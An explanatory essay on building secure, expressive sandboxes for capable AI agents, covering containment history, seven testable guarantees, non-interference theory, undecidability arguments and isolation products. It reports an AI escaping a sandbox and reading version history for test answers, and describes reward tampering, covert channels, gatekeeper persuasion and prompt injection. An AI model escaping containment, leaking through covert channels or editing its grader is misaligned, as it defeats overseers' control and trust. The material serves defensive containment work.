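# Secure and expressive sandboxes for highly capable AI

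## What a sandbox is and why it might make capable AI safe to use

A sandbox is a computing environment that enforces technical limits on what the software inside it can read, change or contact. Programmers have long used sandboxes to run code they do not trust, including malware. AI developers now use them for agents, which are AI models connected to tools that turn the models' outputs into actions, such as running a command or sending a request to a website. The proposal is that a sandbox secure enough to contain a very capable agent, and rich enough for open-ended work, would let people use that agent before anyone can verify its motives.

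### What an agent needs to repair a program

Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a payroll program of several hundred thousand lines. The program underpays some employees after they change departments, and nobody on the staff can find out why. To work as a programmer would, the agent needs the source code, a place to save changed versions of it, the packages of ready-made code the program depends on, and the documentation for those packages. It also needs a shell (a text interface for running commands) to run the program, and tests that compare the program's results on known cases with the right answers, so that it can tell whether a change has fixed the fault or introduced a new one.

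Everything on that list also connects the agent to something the company may care about. Commands run on a machine, which together with its software is called the host. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system, and programs get files, memory and network access by sending it requests called system calls. One way to isolate the agent's commands from the rest of the host is a container, a group of isolated processes that share the host's kernel. A flaw in that kernel can undo the isolation. A virtual machine is an emulated computer with its own kernel, and software called a hypervisor separates it from the host. It usually takes longer to start than a container, but its isolation does not depend on a shared kernel.

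Packages and documentation mostly come over a network. Engineers worry about traffic leaving the sandbox, called egress, because even a request for a web page can carry data out. Many operators therefore allow traffic only to a list of permitted destinations, called an allowlist.

The company relies on the tests to judge the repair. They serve as the grader, meaning the program, model or person that scores an agent's work. A developer may also use such repair jobs to train the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. An agent able to edit the tests could raise its score without repairing anything, and training would then make it edit tests more often.

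### The argument in premises

People still disagree about whether a sandbox can make such an agent safe to use. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who says he tries hard not to work on AI, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) mainly to assess other people's arguments.

1. Nobody can yet verify the motives of a capable model.
2. An agent can do harm only through access to something: a file, a network, a machine, a person.
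3. Machinery that works the same way whatever the agent's motives can limit that access.
4. Within those limits the agent can still do valuable work, and people can take the results out safely.

Therefore people can put a well-bounded agent to work without first settling what it is after.

Motives are hard to verify partly because of how developers test models. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, pointed out that a system aware of a test will probably try to pass it, even if it lacks the property being tested. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence of good motives. A model can also cause trouble without a hostile motive. *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), published by Claude's maker, Anthropic, mentions cases in which Claude escaped a sandbox to complete its task, or searched a project's version history for the answers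 to a coding test. How hard motives are to verify depends partly on what developers can learn by testing and watching a sandboxed agent. If they one day learn to verify motives, strict boundaries will matter less.

The claim that harm needs access is almost self-evident for files and passwords. A password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak from it, and Anthropic notes that this holds whether the leak would have been caused by a user, the model or an outside attacker. But an agent also gains access through the work it hands over. The company will install the repaired payroll program on its own machines, and a programmer will read the agent's account of the changes. The claim is therefore harder to test on the route by which finished work leaves the sandbox than on control of the network and credentials.

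The argument depends mostly on the machinery. *Containment Verification* (2026) gives an example of how a safety guarantee can be independent of the AI's motives. It presents a proof about a layer of software that mediates between an AI and everything outside it. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, and represents the AI as a procedure with an empty body. Since the proof assumes nothing about how the AI works, it covers every action that the layer's interface can express, whatever the model's training, capability or alignment (the fit between its goals and its developers' intentions). It doesn't cover the sandbox, kernel and hardware beneath that layer, which engineers audit but don't prove correct.

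An ordinary sandbox's security may not depend on an agent's motives but may still depend on the limits of its skill, because a skilled agent can find a flaw that an audit missed. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) looked up the major virtualization and sandboxing products in a public vulnerability database. Every product they checked had critical flaws reported within the previous two years. Code isolation, network control, the protection of scoring, the exact guarantees a sandbox must give and the record of failures in 2026 all test the premise about machinery.

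Whether valuable work survives the limits depends partly on the sandbox's expressiveness, the range of wanted tasks that an agent can carry out properly inside it. An agent confined to bare Python could discuss the payroll program and perhaps rewrite a function or two, but it could not repair the program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) encountered this problem when evaluating advanced models, because existing sandboxes might run Python code securely but deny the agent a file system or internet access. In August 2025, AISI described a toolkit it had built and released because no available product combined the security, scale and flexibility it needed. Whether valuable work survives also depends on the checks applied to work that leaves the sandbox.

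### From confined programs to contained AI

Computer scientists studied the underlying problem long before capable AI existed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. If the program does its job badly, the customer has the faulty output as evidence, but there will generally be no sign if it secretly passes the data to the program's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem. He observed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program, and the case for sandboxing agents still depends on that idea.

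Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbade a confined program from calling any other program. He judged this quite impractical because even an innocent program must call the supervisor, roughly what programmers now call the kernel. His more workable rule allowed calls to other programs if they were either trusted or confined themselves. This requires the customer to place a lot of trust in the supervisor. A program can signal to an observer elsewhere on the machine just by varying how heavily it loads the system. Lampson called such a path a covert channel, meaning a way to pass information through something not designed to carry it. Where closing a channel would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

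By 2002, people were imagining a boxed AI that was smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wanted to challenge the view that sealing such an AI in hardware, with one text channel to its programmers, would be enough. He played the AI in two typed conversations, in March and July of that year, each lasting at least two hours. A volunteer played the gatekeeper and would receive $10 in the first and $20 in the second for keeping him in. Babcock and colleagues report that he persuaded gatekeepers to let him out and that other people replicated the result. The players kept the conversations secret, and Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they drew attention to the human gatekeeper as part of the security problem.

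In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed the kind of AI that such a box assumes, an Oracle AI, which acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Even if the box is perfect, the AI can affect the world through what people do with its answers.

Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy then brought the question back to computer security. They wanted a container in which researchers could test AI systems with unknown motives and abilities, but they recognised that a test to find out whether such testing is safe might itself be unsafe. Disconnecting the AI from every network would leave it fewer ways to escape, but would not stop it from tampering with the test records or the hardware. They therefore proposed several overlapping layers of protection, with detectors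 to alert the developers when a layer failed.

Babcock and colleagues also sorted containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment takes about as much effort as adopting a software library, medium containment noticeably reduces performance or convenience, and heavy containment severely hinders the work, for instance by restricting the AI's output to a few multiple-choice questions. In their 2017 guidelines, they expected competing developers to reject heavy measures because anyone who adopted them would fall behind. They also described containment as "not a long-term solution for AI safety", and valued it as a tool for developing systems with sounder goals. The present proposal is more ambitious because the sandbox must provide close to heavy security with a burden that working developers will accept, and must hold during productive use as well as during tests.

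### What changes when the contained system acts

A person decides what to do with the text an Oracle produces, but when the agent repairing the payroll program issues commands, the computer carries out most of them before anyone has read them. Every command uses the kernel, the file system, a package or the tests, and the agent might affect something outside the sandbox through any of these interfaces. Security engineers call the sum of such interfaces the attack surface. An Oracle's designers could shrink it to one narrow channel, but a coding agent needs more than that to do its work.

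Coding agents now routinely receive, without having to persuade anyone, two concessions that did not count as release in the AI-box experiments. Under the protocol Yudkowsky wrote after the second test, the AI player won only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decided to release it. Accepting a complex blueprint from the AI, or granting it an internet connection meant only for fetching pages, was not enough. A company that uses a coding agent accepts repairs that may be too long for anyone to check line by line, and it opens a connection so that the agent can fetch packages.

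Agents also read text written by strangers, such as a package's documentation, which may contain instructions planted to redirect the agent. This attack is known as prompt injection. Someone outside the sandbox could therefore cause harm through a model that has no bad motive, so developers have reason to limit access even for a model they trust.

Anthropic writes that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal company service, which it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier, and that its developers are more productive as a result. Better training can make a failure less likely, but the damage one failure could do, which Anthropic calls the blast radius, grows with the agent's access.

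### Limiting access or approving each action

The obvious alternative to a sandbox is to have a person approve what the agent does. Anthropic tried this with Claude Code, its coding agent, which runs on the user's computer. At launch the agent could read files freely but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a shell command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove they were careless, since most steps in ordinary programming are harmless and an attentive reviewer might approve nearly as many. Anthropic's explanation, which matters more than the percentage, is that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, and it saw this fatigue within weeks.

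Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent may read files, but it may write only within its workspace and has no network access by default. Permission prompts fell by 84%. In the payroll case, the agent could edit the code and run the tests a hundred times without asking, but would have to ask before fetching a package from the web. The 84% figure measures only interruptions, not how much harm the boundary prevented. It does show that most of the requests were for actions that a fixed boundary could cover without a person's judgement. The restrictions also depend on one another. Letting the agent read files freely is tolerable largely because the network is closed, so an agent that reads a file of passwords can't send them anywhere unless somebody opens a connection.

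A developer can also let another model handle the approvals. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier trained to sort commands into safe and risky. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for. If the misses were independent, the classifier would have a slightly better than even chance of missing at least one in a job with four such actions. Anthropic therefore treats the classifier as one layer inside a sandbox, not a substitute for it. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override*, a trade-press commentary, distinguishes a policy that an agent should follow from a control that stops it from acting.

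Supervision is still useful once a boundary exists. Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works, so they seem to watch its general direction rather than each step. This kind of supervision takes technical knowledge and attention, and Anthropic expects it to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once. Claude Cowork is for office workers who may never have used a shell, so Anthropic did not rely on them to judge commands. It ran the agent's code in a virtual machine that could access only the folders the user had chosen to share.

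## What the sandbox must guarantee

An agent could stay inside the payroll company's sandbox and still edit the tests used to judge its work, leave a file for the next agent, or falsify the record of what it did. "No escape" is therefore too loose a requirement to build or test against. Seven narrower guarantees cover these cases, and each has a test that can reveal a violation. Most of these tests use a scripted stand-in, an ordinary program that attempts forbidden actions on command, because a real agent might not attempt them while being watched.

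### Seven guarantees and their tests

1. The agent affects nothing outside except through declared outputs, which in the payroll job are the changed source files and a written account of the changes. Engineers can run two stand-ins from the same starting state and have both hand in identical files, while one otherwise sits idle and the other works the processor, disk and network as hard as it can. Any other difference outside, even in how fast a neighbouring program runs, is a breach.

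2. The agent has no access to the reward channel, meaning the whole path from its work through the grader to its score. It may raise the score by repairing the program. Raising it by changing or reading the channel is reward tampering. A stand-in can submit the same unrepaired program again and again while altering everything else within reach, and the score should never move. To catch reading, engineers can hide a random number in the grader's private tests and then search the sandbox for it.

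3. The agent acquires no outside computing power, money or credentials. The test compares the company's cloud bills, accounts and active passwords before and after the job. Engineers can also plant decoy passwords that open nothing but raise an alarm when anyone tries them.

4. Agents that the company wants separate cannot communicate. If one agent writes the repair and another reviews it, a private signal between them could make the review worthless. Engineers can give one stand-in a random bit and have another guess it. A success rate reliably above 50% over many trials reveals a channel.

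5. Nothing the agent did survives a reset. A stand-in tries to leave a mark everywhere it can write, and engineers then reset the sandbox and compare it with a clean copy. They have to include firmware, the software stored inside hardware devices, because wiping a disk leaves it untouched.

6. The agent cannot falsify what its overseers observe. A stand-in carries out a known series of actions and then tries to alter or delete the record. The log should still match the series exactly.

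7. People outside can stop the agent without its cooperation. Engineers cut it off at random moments, including while its code ignores every request to quit, and check that no process or scheduled job keeps running.

A breach of one guarantee can undo another. For example, an agent that has rented a server elsewhere will keep running after its operators switch off the sandbox. Babcock and colleagues describe how a scoring fault could lead to an escape, using the example of an AI that plays Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. Human players have already found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to 2³¹ − 1 (about 2.1 billion), the most its score field can hold. If the software around the game stores scores in a larger field, the AI has a reason to break into that software too. It would then be running code on the server, even though its only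 goal was a higher score.

### An earlier list, made for testing

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues drew up six requirements for their test container. Four closely match guarantees above: blocking unintended channels, protecting logs and debugging information, supporting a secure reset, and isolating simultaneous tests from one another. Their requirement on channels is broader than the one above because it also covers unintended inputs, such as deleted files that a program can still read from a disk's free space. The payroll company should want this too, because old salary records on a reused disk would give the agent data that nobody meant to share, and a rule about effects on the outside doesn't forbid reading them.

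Their other two requirements are reliable tripwires, which are checks that halt the AI or alert its developers when something looks wrong, and reproducibility, which means that a second run on the same inputs gives the same result. A tripwire is of little use if the agent can't then be stopped. Reproducibility matters mainly for testing, since without it a difference between two runs may be due to chance. Runs are hard to reproduce when the agent reads live web pages, but engineers can record every response it receives and the seed for its random numbers.

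In slides on the same problem, Babcock and colleagues added that the container should run only the code its developers want, in the places they want. This suits a fixed program under test, but a coding agent is meant to write and run new code, so only the limit on where code runs applies to it.

Their list has no separate entries for reward, outside resources or stopping the agent, although they expected many AI systems to try to control their own tests and gain access to outside resources. All three matter more once an agent does productive work and its developers train it on the scores.

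### Non-interference

The guarantee about declared outputs can be stated precisely as non-interference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined in *Security Policies and Security Models*. They represented a computer system as a state machine, where a user's command can change the state and what each user sees depends on the state. One group of users is non-interfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

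To make this exact, take any sequence *w* of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it. Let purge(*w*) be what remains after deleting every command from group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with group *H* if, for every sequence *w* and every user *u* in *H*:

what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after purge(*w*)

If *G* contains only the agent and *H* contains everyone outside the sandbox, then everyone in *H* must see exactly what they would have seen if the agent had done nothing. This would contain the agent perfectly, but it would also prevent anyone outside from receiving the repair.

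The company wants the agent to influence the outside only through an output gate, the checks that work must pass before it leaves the sandbox and takes effect. Goguen and Meseguer hoped to express such arrangements by listing who may influence whom. In this case, the agent may influence the gate and the gate may influence outsiders, but the agent may not influence outsiders. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains why this fails. Under the 1982 definition, the ban on influencing outsiders also covers influence through the gate. Deleting the agent's commands changes the repair that comes out, so even a repair that passed the gate's checks would count as a breach.

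Rushby adopted a correction by Haigh and Young that deletes fewer commands. The procedure works backwards from the end of the sequence, maintaining a set of parties whose actions can still legitimately reach the observer. The set starts with only the observer. If the party who gave a command may directly influence anyone in the set, the procedure keeps the command and adds that party to the set. Otherwise, it deletes the command.

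Suppose the agent edits a file, the gate releases the file, and the agent then makes another edit. Working backwards, we remove the last edit, because the agent may not directly influence outsiders. We keep the release and add the gate to the set, so we also keep the first edit. Outsiders must therefore see the same thing whether or not the last edit happened. The definition doesn't specify what the gate should check, so even a gate that released everything would satisfy it. Rushby treats the choice of checks as a separate problem.

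### Why the guarantee covers every policy

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing each action from what it has seen so far. Since the definition covers every sequence of commands, it covers whatever any policy could produce. For the payroll agent, let *D*(*p*) be the declared outputs under policy *p*, including when they appear, and let *V*(*p*) be everything outsiders can observe. With all other inputs fixed, the requirement is:

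for all policies *p* and *q*, if *D*(*p*) = *D*(*q*), then *V*(*p*) = *V*(*q*)

The agent's policy may affect the outside world only through the declared outputs. McLean similarly concluded in *Security Models and Information Flow* that models of this kind must treat programs as explicit inputs to the system.

Tests can support only a much weaker claim. An agent that chooses among ten commands at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a million test runs cover at most one in 10¹⁴ of them. The untested sequences may include the ones a capable agent would save until after the test. Even for a single run, a clean log doesn't show that nothing leaked, because a leak means that what outsiders see depends on what the agent does. Detecting that dependence requires comparing at least two runs in which the agent acted differently.

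A proof can cover every sequence without trying them all. For the basic definition, without a gate, Rushby gives three conditions on single steps:

- If two states look the same to an observer, the observer's own commands return the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to an observer, they still look the same after the same command in each.
- A command from anyone who may not influence the observer leaves the state looking the same to that observer.

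If all three hold, deleting the forbidden commands never changes the observer's view, however long the sequence of commands. An engineer can therefore check each kind of command once. Rushby derived a modified version for systems with a gate, checked the proof by machine, and argued that Haigh and Young's corresponding theorem was wrong. Even specialists had repeatedly misunderstood this guarantee, which is a good reason to have other people check the specification as well as the code.

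### Limiting leaks that nobody can close

Few real machines meet the exact condition, because they have covert channels like the one Lampson described. His fallback was to cap how much information these channels can carry. The cap has to be low, because at one bit per second an agent could leak a 256-bit encryption key in under five minutes. At a thousandth of that rate, one agent would need about 71 hours, but nine agents sending different parts of the key would need only about eight. The cap should therefore apply to all the agents combined. Even a low cap cannot prevent harm from a very short message, since a single bit is enough to trigger something that an accomplice has already prepared.

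Operators could also limit the declared outputs, as heavy containment does. One version, from the 2017 guidelines by Babcock and colleagues, shuffles the answers to a few yes/no questions before anyone sees them. Ten such questions allow only 1,024 different replies, which leaves little room for a hidden message or a persuasive argument. But a payroll repair takes more than ten bits, so for useful work operators have to allow a large declared output and check its content. A rate limit is still practical on covert channels.

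### The trusted computing base

Each guarantee holds only if certain hardware and software work correctly. Security engineers call this hardware and software the trusted computing base. Rushby makes part of this dependence explicit in his account of a reference monitor, the component that checks every access against the rules. He assumes that a command's output depends only on data its user may read, that any new values it writes depend only on such data, and that it changes only data its user may alter. Given these assumptions and access rules that fit the policy, he proves non-interference. If a kernel flaw lets a command write to data its user may not alter, the proof is still valid but no longer applies to the machine.

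Hardware faults can compromise a sandbox even if its software is flawless. In some memory chips, frequent access to certain rows can flip bits in a neighbouring row, a fault known as Rowhammer. A program could use this fault to change data it has no permission to alter, without breaking any rule in the software. Babcock and colleagues note that researchers had already corrupted memory this way from within a JavaScript interpreter, the kind of program that runs code from web pages.

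The guarantees depend on different components. Stopping an agent may depend on little more than a power switch, if no copy of the agent is running elsewhere. A reset depends on firmware, and the slides list graphics processors, USB devices and disk controllers as places where malicious code could persist. Separation between agents depends on every component they share. An operator can protect some guarantees from a flaw that breaks others, for example by keeping the grader and the logs on a different machine from the agent.

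The amount of code a sandbox must trust matters because people have to inspect all of it. If the payroll agent needed a graphics processor, its sandbox would probably have to trust the driver software that operates it. Babcock and colleagues quote a former Nvidia developer who estimated in 2015 that such a driver had one to two million lines of code for the hardware layers, plus about another million for each programming interface.

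Goguen and Meseguer suggested proving the guarantee for a simple description of the system, then proving that each more detailed version correctly implements the one before it. This method can extend the guarantee towards the running code, but it still doesn't cover anything the description omits. They acknowledged that users could presumably get information through channels outside the system, which they did not try to model.

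### Does computability theory rule out containment?

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) makes the well-known argument that no engineering could ever contain a sufficiently intelligent machine. The argument is based on the halting problem, which is the task of deciding, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can do this.

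Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. They take this to require a procedure, Harm, that examines any program and its input and correctly answers whether running the program will harm people. They then argue by contradiction:

1. Take any program *T* and any input *I*.
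2. Build a new program that runs *T* on *I* and, if *T* ever stops, performs a harmful act.
3. Running *T* by itself harms nobody, so the new program does harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether *T* stops on *I*.
5. No procedure can do that for every *T* and *I*, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues works for the problem they define, but a sandbox doesn't have to solve that problem. For example, a sandbox with no route to a bank blocks a fraudulent transfer whether or not *T* ever stops, so nobody has to predict what will happen. The proof also depends on isolation being safe, since Alfonseca and colleagues count running *T* as harmless because a Turing machine, the abstract computer in their argument, has no contact with the outside world.

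Their definition also requires more than security, because the control strategy must allow every harmless action. A sandbox can block thousands of harmless actions along with the dangerous ones, which makes it less expressive but no less secure.

Alfonseca and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that complete isolation would give up the enormous benefits of a superintelligent machine. They add that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for scheduling trains. A machine that takes the state of the world as its input is far less restricted, but the boundary around it can be restricted enough to verify, like the software layer in the Dafny proof described earlier.

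*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes the result from within computability theory. Alfonseca and colleagues also appeal to Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Fox replies that containment depends on how a program computes as well as on its final output. Two programs could return the same innocent answer, but if only one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before answering, anyone watching that memory would have the secret. Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that distinguish two such programs, so Fox considers it an open question whether containment is decidable.

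Fox's objection is narrow. He accepts that containment is undecidable if it concerns outputs alone, and he suspects that it is undecidable on his own definition too, because an AI might persuade someone to release it, as Yudkowsky did in three of the five role-playing games that Fox counts. Those games are evidence about human gatekeepers and have little bearing on whether a decision procedure exists.

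The undecidability argument matters more for work that leaves the sandbox. The payroll repair is a program, and the company will run it on machines that can pay salaries. No checker can correctly decide, for every possible repair, whether it will do harm there, so any checker must reject some harmless repairs, pass some harmful ones or sometimes give no answer. The company can make checking easier by accepting only restricted repairs, such as a change to one calculation that cannot open files or use the network.

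Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people already run billions of programs without proof of safety and have good practical reasons for confidence, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on how capable the machine might be, and the theorem doesn't strengthen it.

### Whether a secure box is feasible

Even if no theorem forbids a secure box, people disagree about whether anyone could build one. One optimist argued in an online discussion of AI safety that it is surprisingly easy. The proposal was to remove the AI's access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, so that its computations would always give the same results and it could learn nothing about the machine around it from timing. Only random hardware errors would remain, such as bits flipped by cosmic rays, and the AI could learn nothing from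 pure noise. The developers would also restrict the training data to material that reveals nothing about humans. The optimist claimed that even selfish developers would adopt these measures, because they would reduce performance little or not at all.

Other participants objected that an error can be informative even if its timing is random, because the way a calculation goes wrong may reveal how the machine stores numbers. They also doubted that developers could remove every trace of humanity from the data, because even the choice and format of abstract mathematics problems hint at human technology and psychology. And an AI that knows so little can do few useful jobs. To design a faster processor, for example, it would need to know a lot about existing factories and tools. Withholding that knowledge reduces performance however fast the AI runs, and competitors would be tempted to supply it.

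The objection about usefulness seems decisive for the payroll agent, a language model trained on human writing that has to read the company's code. Fox, too, calls a completely contained machine pointless in practice because it could not help with any real-world problem. Removing clocks and randomness is still worthwhile where the work allows it, since it makes runs easier to repeat and gives the agent less information. The agent can still signal to an outside observer by varying its workload, because the observer has their own clock.

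Pessimists point out that engineers can close only the channels they know about. The slides by Babcock and colleagues include a 2015 demonstration in which a program's pattern of memory access produced radio signals that a reprogrammed mobile phone could pick up. A list of the computer's network connections would not have included that channel. In their guidelines, the researchers suggest that an AI might send a message by varying its power consumption, and they presume there are other routes nobody has thought of. They saw no reason to believe that any of the sandboxing products they examined could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, or ever would. They also cite the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that in the long run "confinement is intrinsically impractical".

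This is a strong argument against certifying any list of channels as complete, but it doesn't show that every box leaks something useful. A channel needs a receiver as well as a sender, and an operator can limit the receivers without knowing how the signal would travel. Shielding, distance, a separate power supply and a ban on phones nearby each deal with a whole class of channels. Fox adds that no machine, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics, though he admits that people may never fully know those laws. These physical precautions suit a dedicated laboratory better than a company that rents space on shared servers.

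Babcock and colleagues set a standard between these positions, calling a design sound if enough independent review can eventually make people confident in it, even if it needs a few simple repairs along the way. The overlapping layers of protection they propose should also differ in kind. If each of three layers had a one in a hundred chance of containing a flaw that a given agent could exploit, and the flaws were independent, the agent would get through all three in only one case in a million. But if all three layers run on the same processor, a single processor flaw might let the agent through all of them.

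## Isolating the code the agent runs

The payroll agent has to open a source file before it can repair anything. Programs open files through system calls, so the sandbox's security depends largely on which kernel handles those calls and how much code the agent's commands share with the host.

### Opening one file

The lightest boundary is a set of rules that the host's kernel applies to a program and everything it starts. Linux has several kinds. Namespaces give the program its own view of resources such as the file tree, so it cannot refer to files outside that view. Seccomp blocks chosen system calls, and Landlock limits which folders the program may read or write. When the agent's command tries to open a file, the host kernel checks the request against these rules and, if they allow it, opens a real file on the host's disk.

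*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox for developers' computers built mainly from seccomp and Landlock. When a program tries to open a file, a seccomp filter receives only the memory address of the file name. A supervising program could read the name at that address and approve the call, but another part of the sandboxed program could then change the name before the kernel reads it. Sandlock therefore leaves all access rules about file names to Landlock, which applies them inside the kernel. For network rules that depend on the exact destination, the supervisor copies the request, checks the copy and carries it out on the sandboxed program's behalf.

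A flaw in the host kernel could defeat all of these checks. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine for hostile code on servers shared by several customers. But the restrictions hinder ordinary work very little. Python, Node and two common build and test tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders.

A container combines these kernel features with a complete file tree, usually built from an image that holds the libraries a program needs. The host kernel looks up the agent's file in that tree. A defect would again expose the shared kernel, and the container runtime, which assembles the tree and starts the processes, can also have defects. Almost any Linux program runs in a container, but an agent that must change kernel settings or start its own containers usually needs extra privileges, which weaken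 the isolation.

gVisor, made by Google, puts another kernel in between. It is an ordinary program, called the Sentry, that receives the agent's system calls and carries out most of them itself. The Sentry checks the request for the file and asks the host kernel only for the few operations it needs. Most defects in Linux are therefore out of the agent's reach, and an agent that took over the Sentry would still face a seccomp filter on what the Sentry may ask of the host. The extra code slows programs that make many system calls, as build tools do. Programs also fail if they need a kernel feature that the Sentry doesn't provide, such as io_uring, a fast method of reading and writing data.

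A microVM is a virtual machine with only the few devices that a server program needs. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code, is a well-known example. When the agent's command opens a file in a microVM, the virtual machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel, checks permissions and finds the file on a virtual disk, so the file name never reaches the host. If the contents aren't already in memory, the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk, and a program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, reads them from a disk image. An agent that controlled the whole guest kernel would still need a defect in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor to get any further.

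*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a sandbox that runs each job in its own microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. It calls microVMs the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough to give every job a separate one. But a microVM has to run on either a physical server or a rented virtual machine that allows another one inside it, and many cloud servers are neither.

A full virtual machine handles the file the same way but emulates more hardware, such as a display and USB ports. It can run Windows or a desktop program that a microVM can't. It also starts more slowly and has more device code that could contain a bug that exposes the host.

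If the agent's code runs on a separate computer, the request never leaves that machine. The agent and the company's other systems share only the network, any storage or remote-management equipment attached to both, and perhaps a power supply. Programs run at full speed, but the company has to buy the machine, and resetting it properly means restoring its firmware as well as its disk. A separate computer suits one long job far better than training, which may need thousands of sandboxes for a few minutes each.

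### Start-up time and throughput

Wang and Zheng timed a command that only prints a word. It took about 6 milliseconds under Sandlock, which added about 5 of them. Docker, the most widely used container software, took about a quarter of a second, roughly 44 times as long. They also tested Redis, a database that handles many small requests. Redis completed 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 with no sandbox, a difference within the variation between runs. Under Docker it reached about 76% of its speed with no sandbox, and its slowest requests took about three times as long.

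Sandlock's own developers produced these results on one workstation. Their feature comparison also lists start-up times of about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap, a tool that sets up namespaces, 100 for Firecracker and 200 for gVisor. These times are only rough guides, because the developers don't describe any test behind them.

Start-up time matters most if every command gets a fresh sandbox. For a thousand short commands, Sandlock would add about five seconds and Docker more than four minutes. The payroll company could instead start one container for the whole job, which would add only a quarter of a second in total, but each command could then access whatever earlier commands had left behind.

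Throughput depends on how often a request leaves the fast path through the kernel. With a supervisor checking every network message, a short exchange between two programs under Sandlock took 55 microseconds instead of 20. That delay would be negligible for an agent waiting a second or more for a model's reply, but it would noticeably slow a program that sends millions of small messages.

The machinery around an isolation boundary can add more overhead than the boundary itself. *Sandman* (2026) describes a service that supplies sandboxes for reinforcement learning. Creating a sandbox took a median of 2.2 seconds, or 3.7 seconds with network guards in both directions. Even with those guards, *Sandman* does not claim protection against a malicious program from another customer on the same machine.

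### Five products compared

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products on one physical server with each product's default settings. They distinguish a product from its engine, the software that does the isolating. They took three of their six measures by examining running sandboxes: what the engine can request from the host kernel, what information about the host leaks into the sandbox, and whether an operator can add further protections. The other three came from public records: disclosed vulnerabilities, how quickly they were fixed, and fuzzing (feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to find crashes). The table gives their results as of May 2026.

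| Product and engine | Type | Host system calls allowed by filter | Host details leaked, out of 28 | Flaws disclosed in two years (escape-class) | Updates to the engine | Public fuzzing of the engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, Firecracker | microVM | 55 | 0 | 2 (2) | same version for 399 days if self-hosted | none |
| Arrakis, Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | filtered, number unknown | 1 | 2 (1) | same version for 471 days | tests compiled but not run |
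| Microsandbox, libkrun | microVM | no filter | 0 | 0 | every one to three months | none |
| gVisor, runsc | user-space kernel | 84 | 2 | 3 (0) | current | continuous |
| Daytona, runc | container | no filter | 10 | 4 (4) | current | two narrow tests |

A flaw is escape-class if it could let the sandbox's contents affect the host.

The three types differ most clearly in how much they use the host kernel. During a data-analysis task, the host received 8 different kinds of system call from Arrakis's monitor, 13 from E2B's, 25 from Microsandbox, 41 from gVisor and 62 from Daytona. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested access to 14 kernel facilities that earlier attacks had exploited. Programs could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both Microsandbox and Daytona, and 12 in Arrakis. These counts are hard to compare across types because a facility inside a microVM normally belongs to the guest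 kernel, while one inside a container belongs to the host kernel.

Leaked details can help an agent work out which flaws a host is likely to have. Daytona revealed the exact kernel version, the processor's microcode revision and the serial numbers of the host's disks. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and product name because the Sentry did not yet replace those entries with its own. Arrakis leaked only the processor's model name, because of a setting that an operator can change.

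A narrow interface doesn't guarantee sound code behind it. Firecracker has the tightest filter of the five engines, yet both of its recent flaws were of a kind that can let code escape the sandbox. One was in its virtual device code and the other in the program that launches it, though nobody has published a complete takeover of the host through either. The serious flaw in Cloud Hypervisor was in its virtual disk, which the payroll agent's file passes through. Over the same two years, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 disclosed flaws. A container exposes its host to any of them that an ordinary program can trigger, while in a microVM those flaws mostly affect the guest.

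Libkrun has no known vulnerabilities, probably because few people have looked for them. It had no public fuzzing, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no academic study of its security. They rank gVisor highest on fuzzing because Google tests it continuously and publishes the results. Cloud Hypervisor has 18 fuzzing tests, including one for its virtual disk, but its developers only checked that the tests compiled. A person auditing the code by hand found the flaw in the virtual disk.

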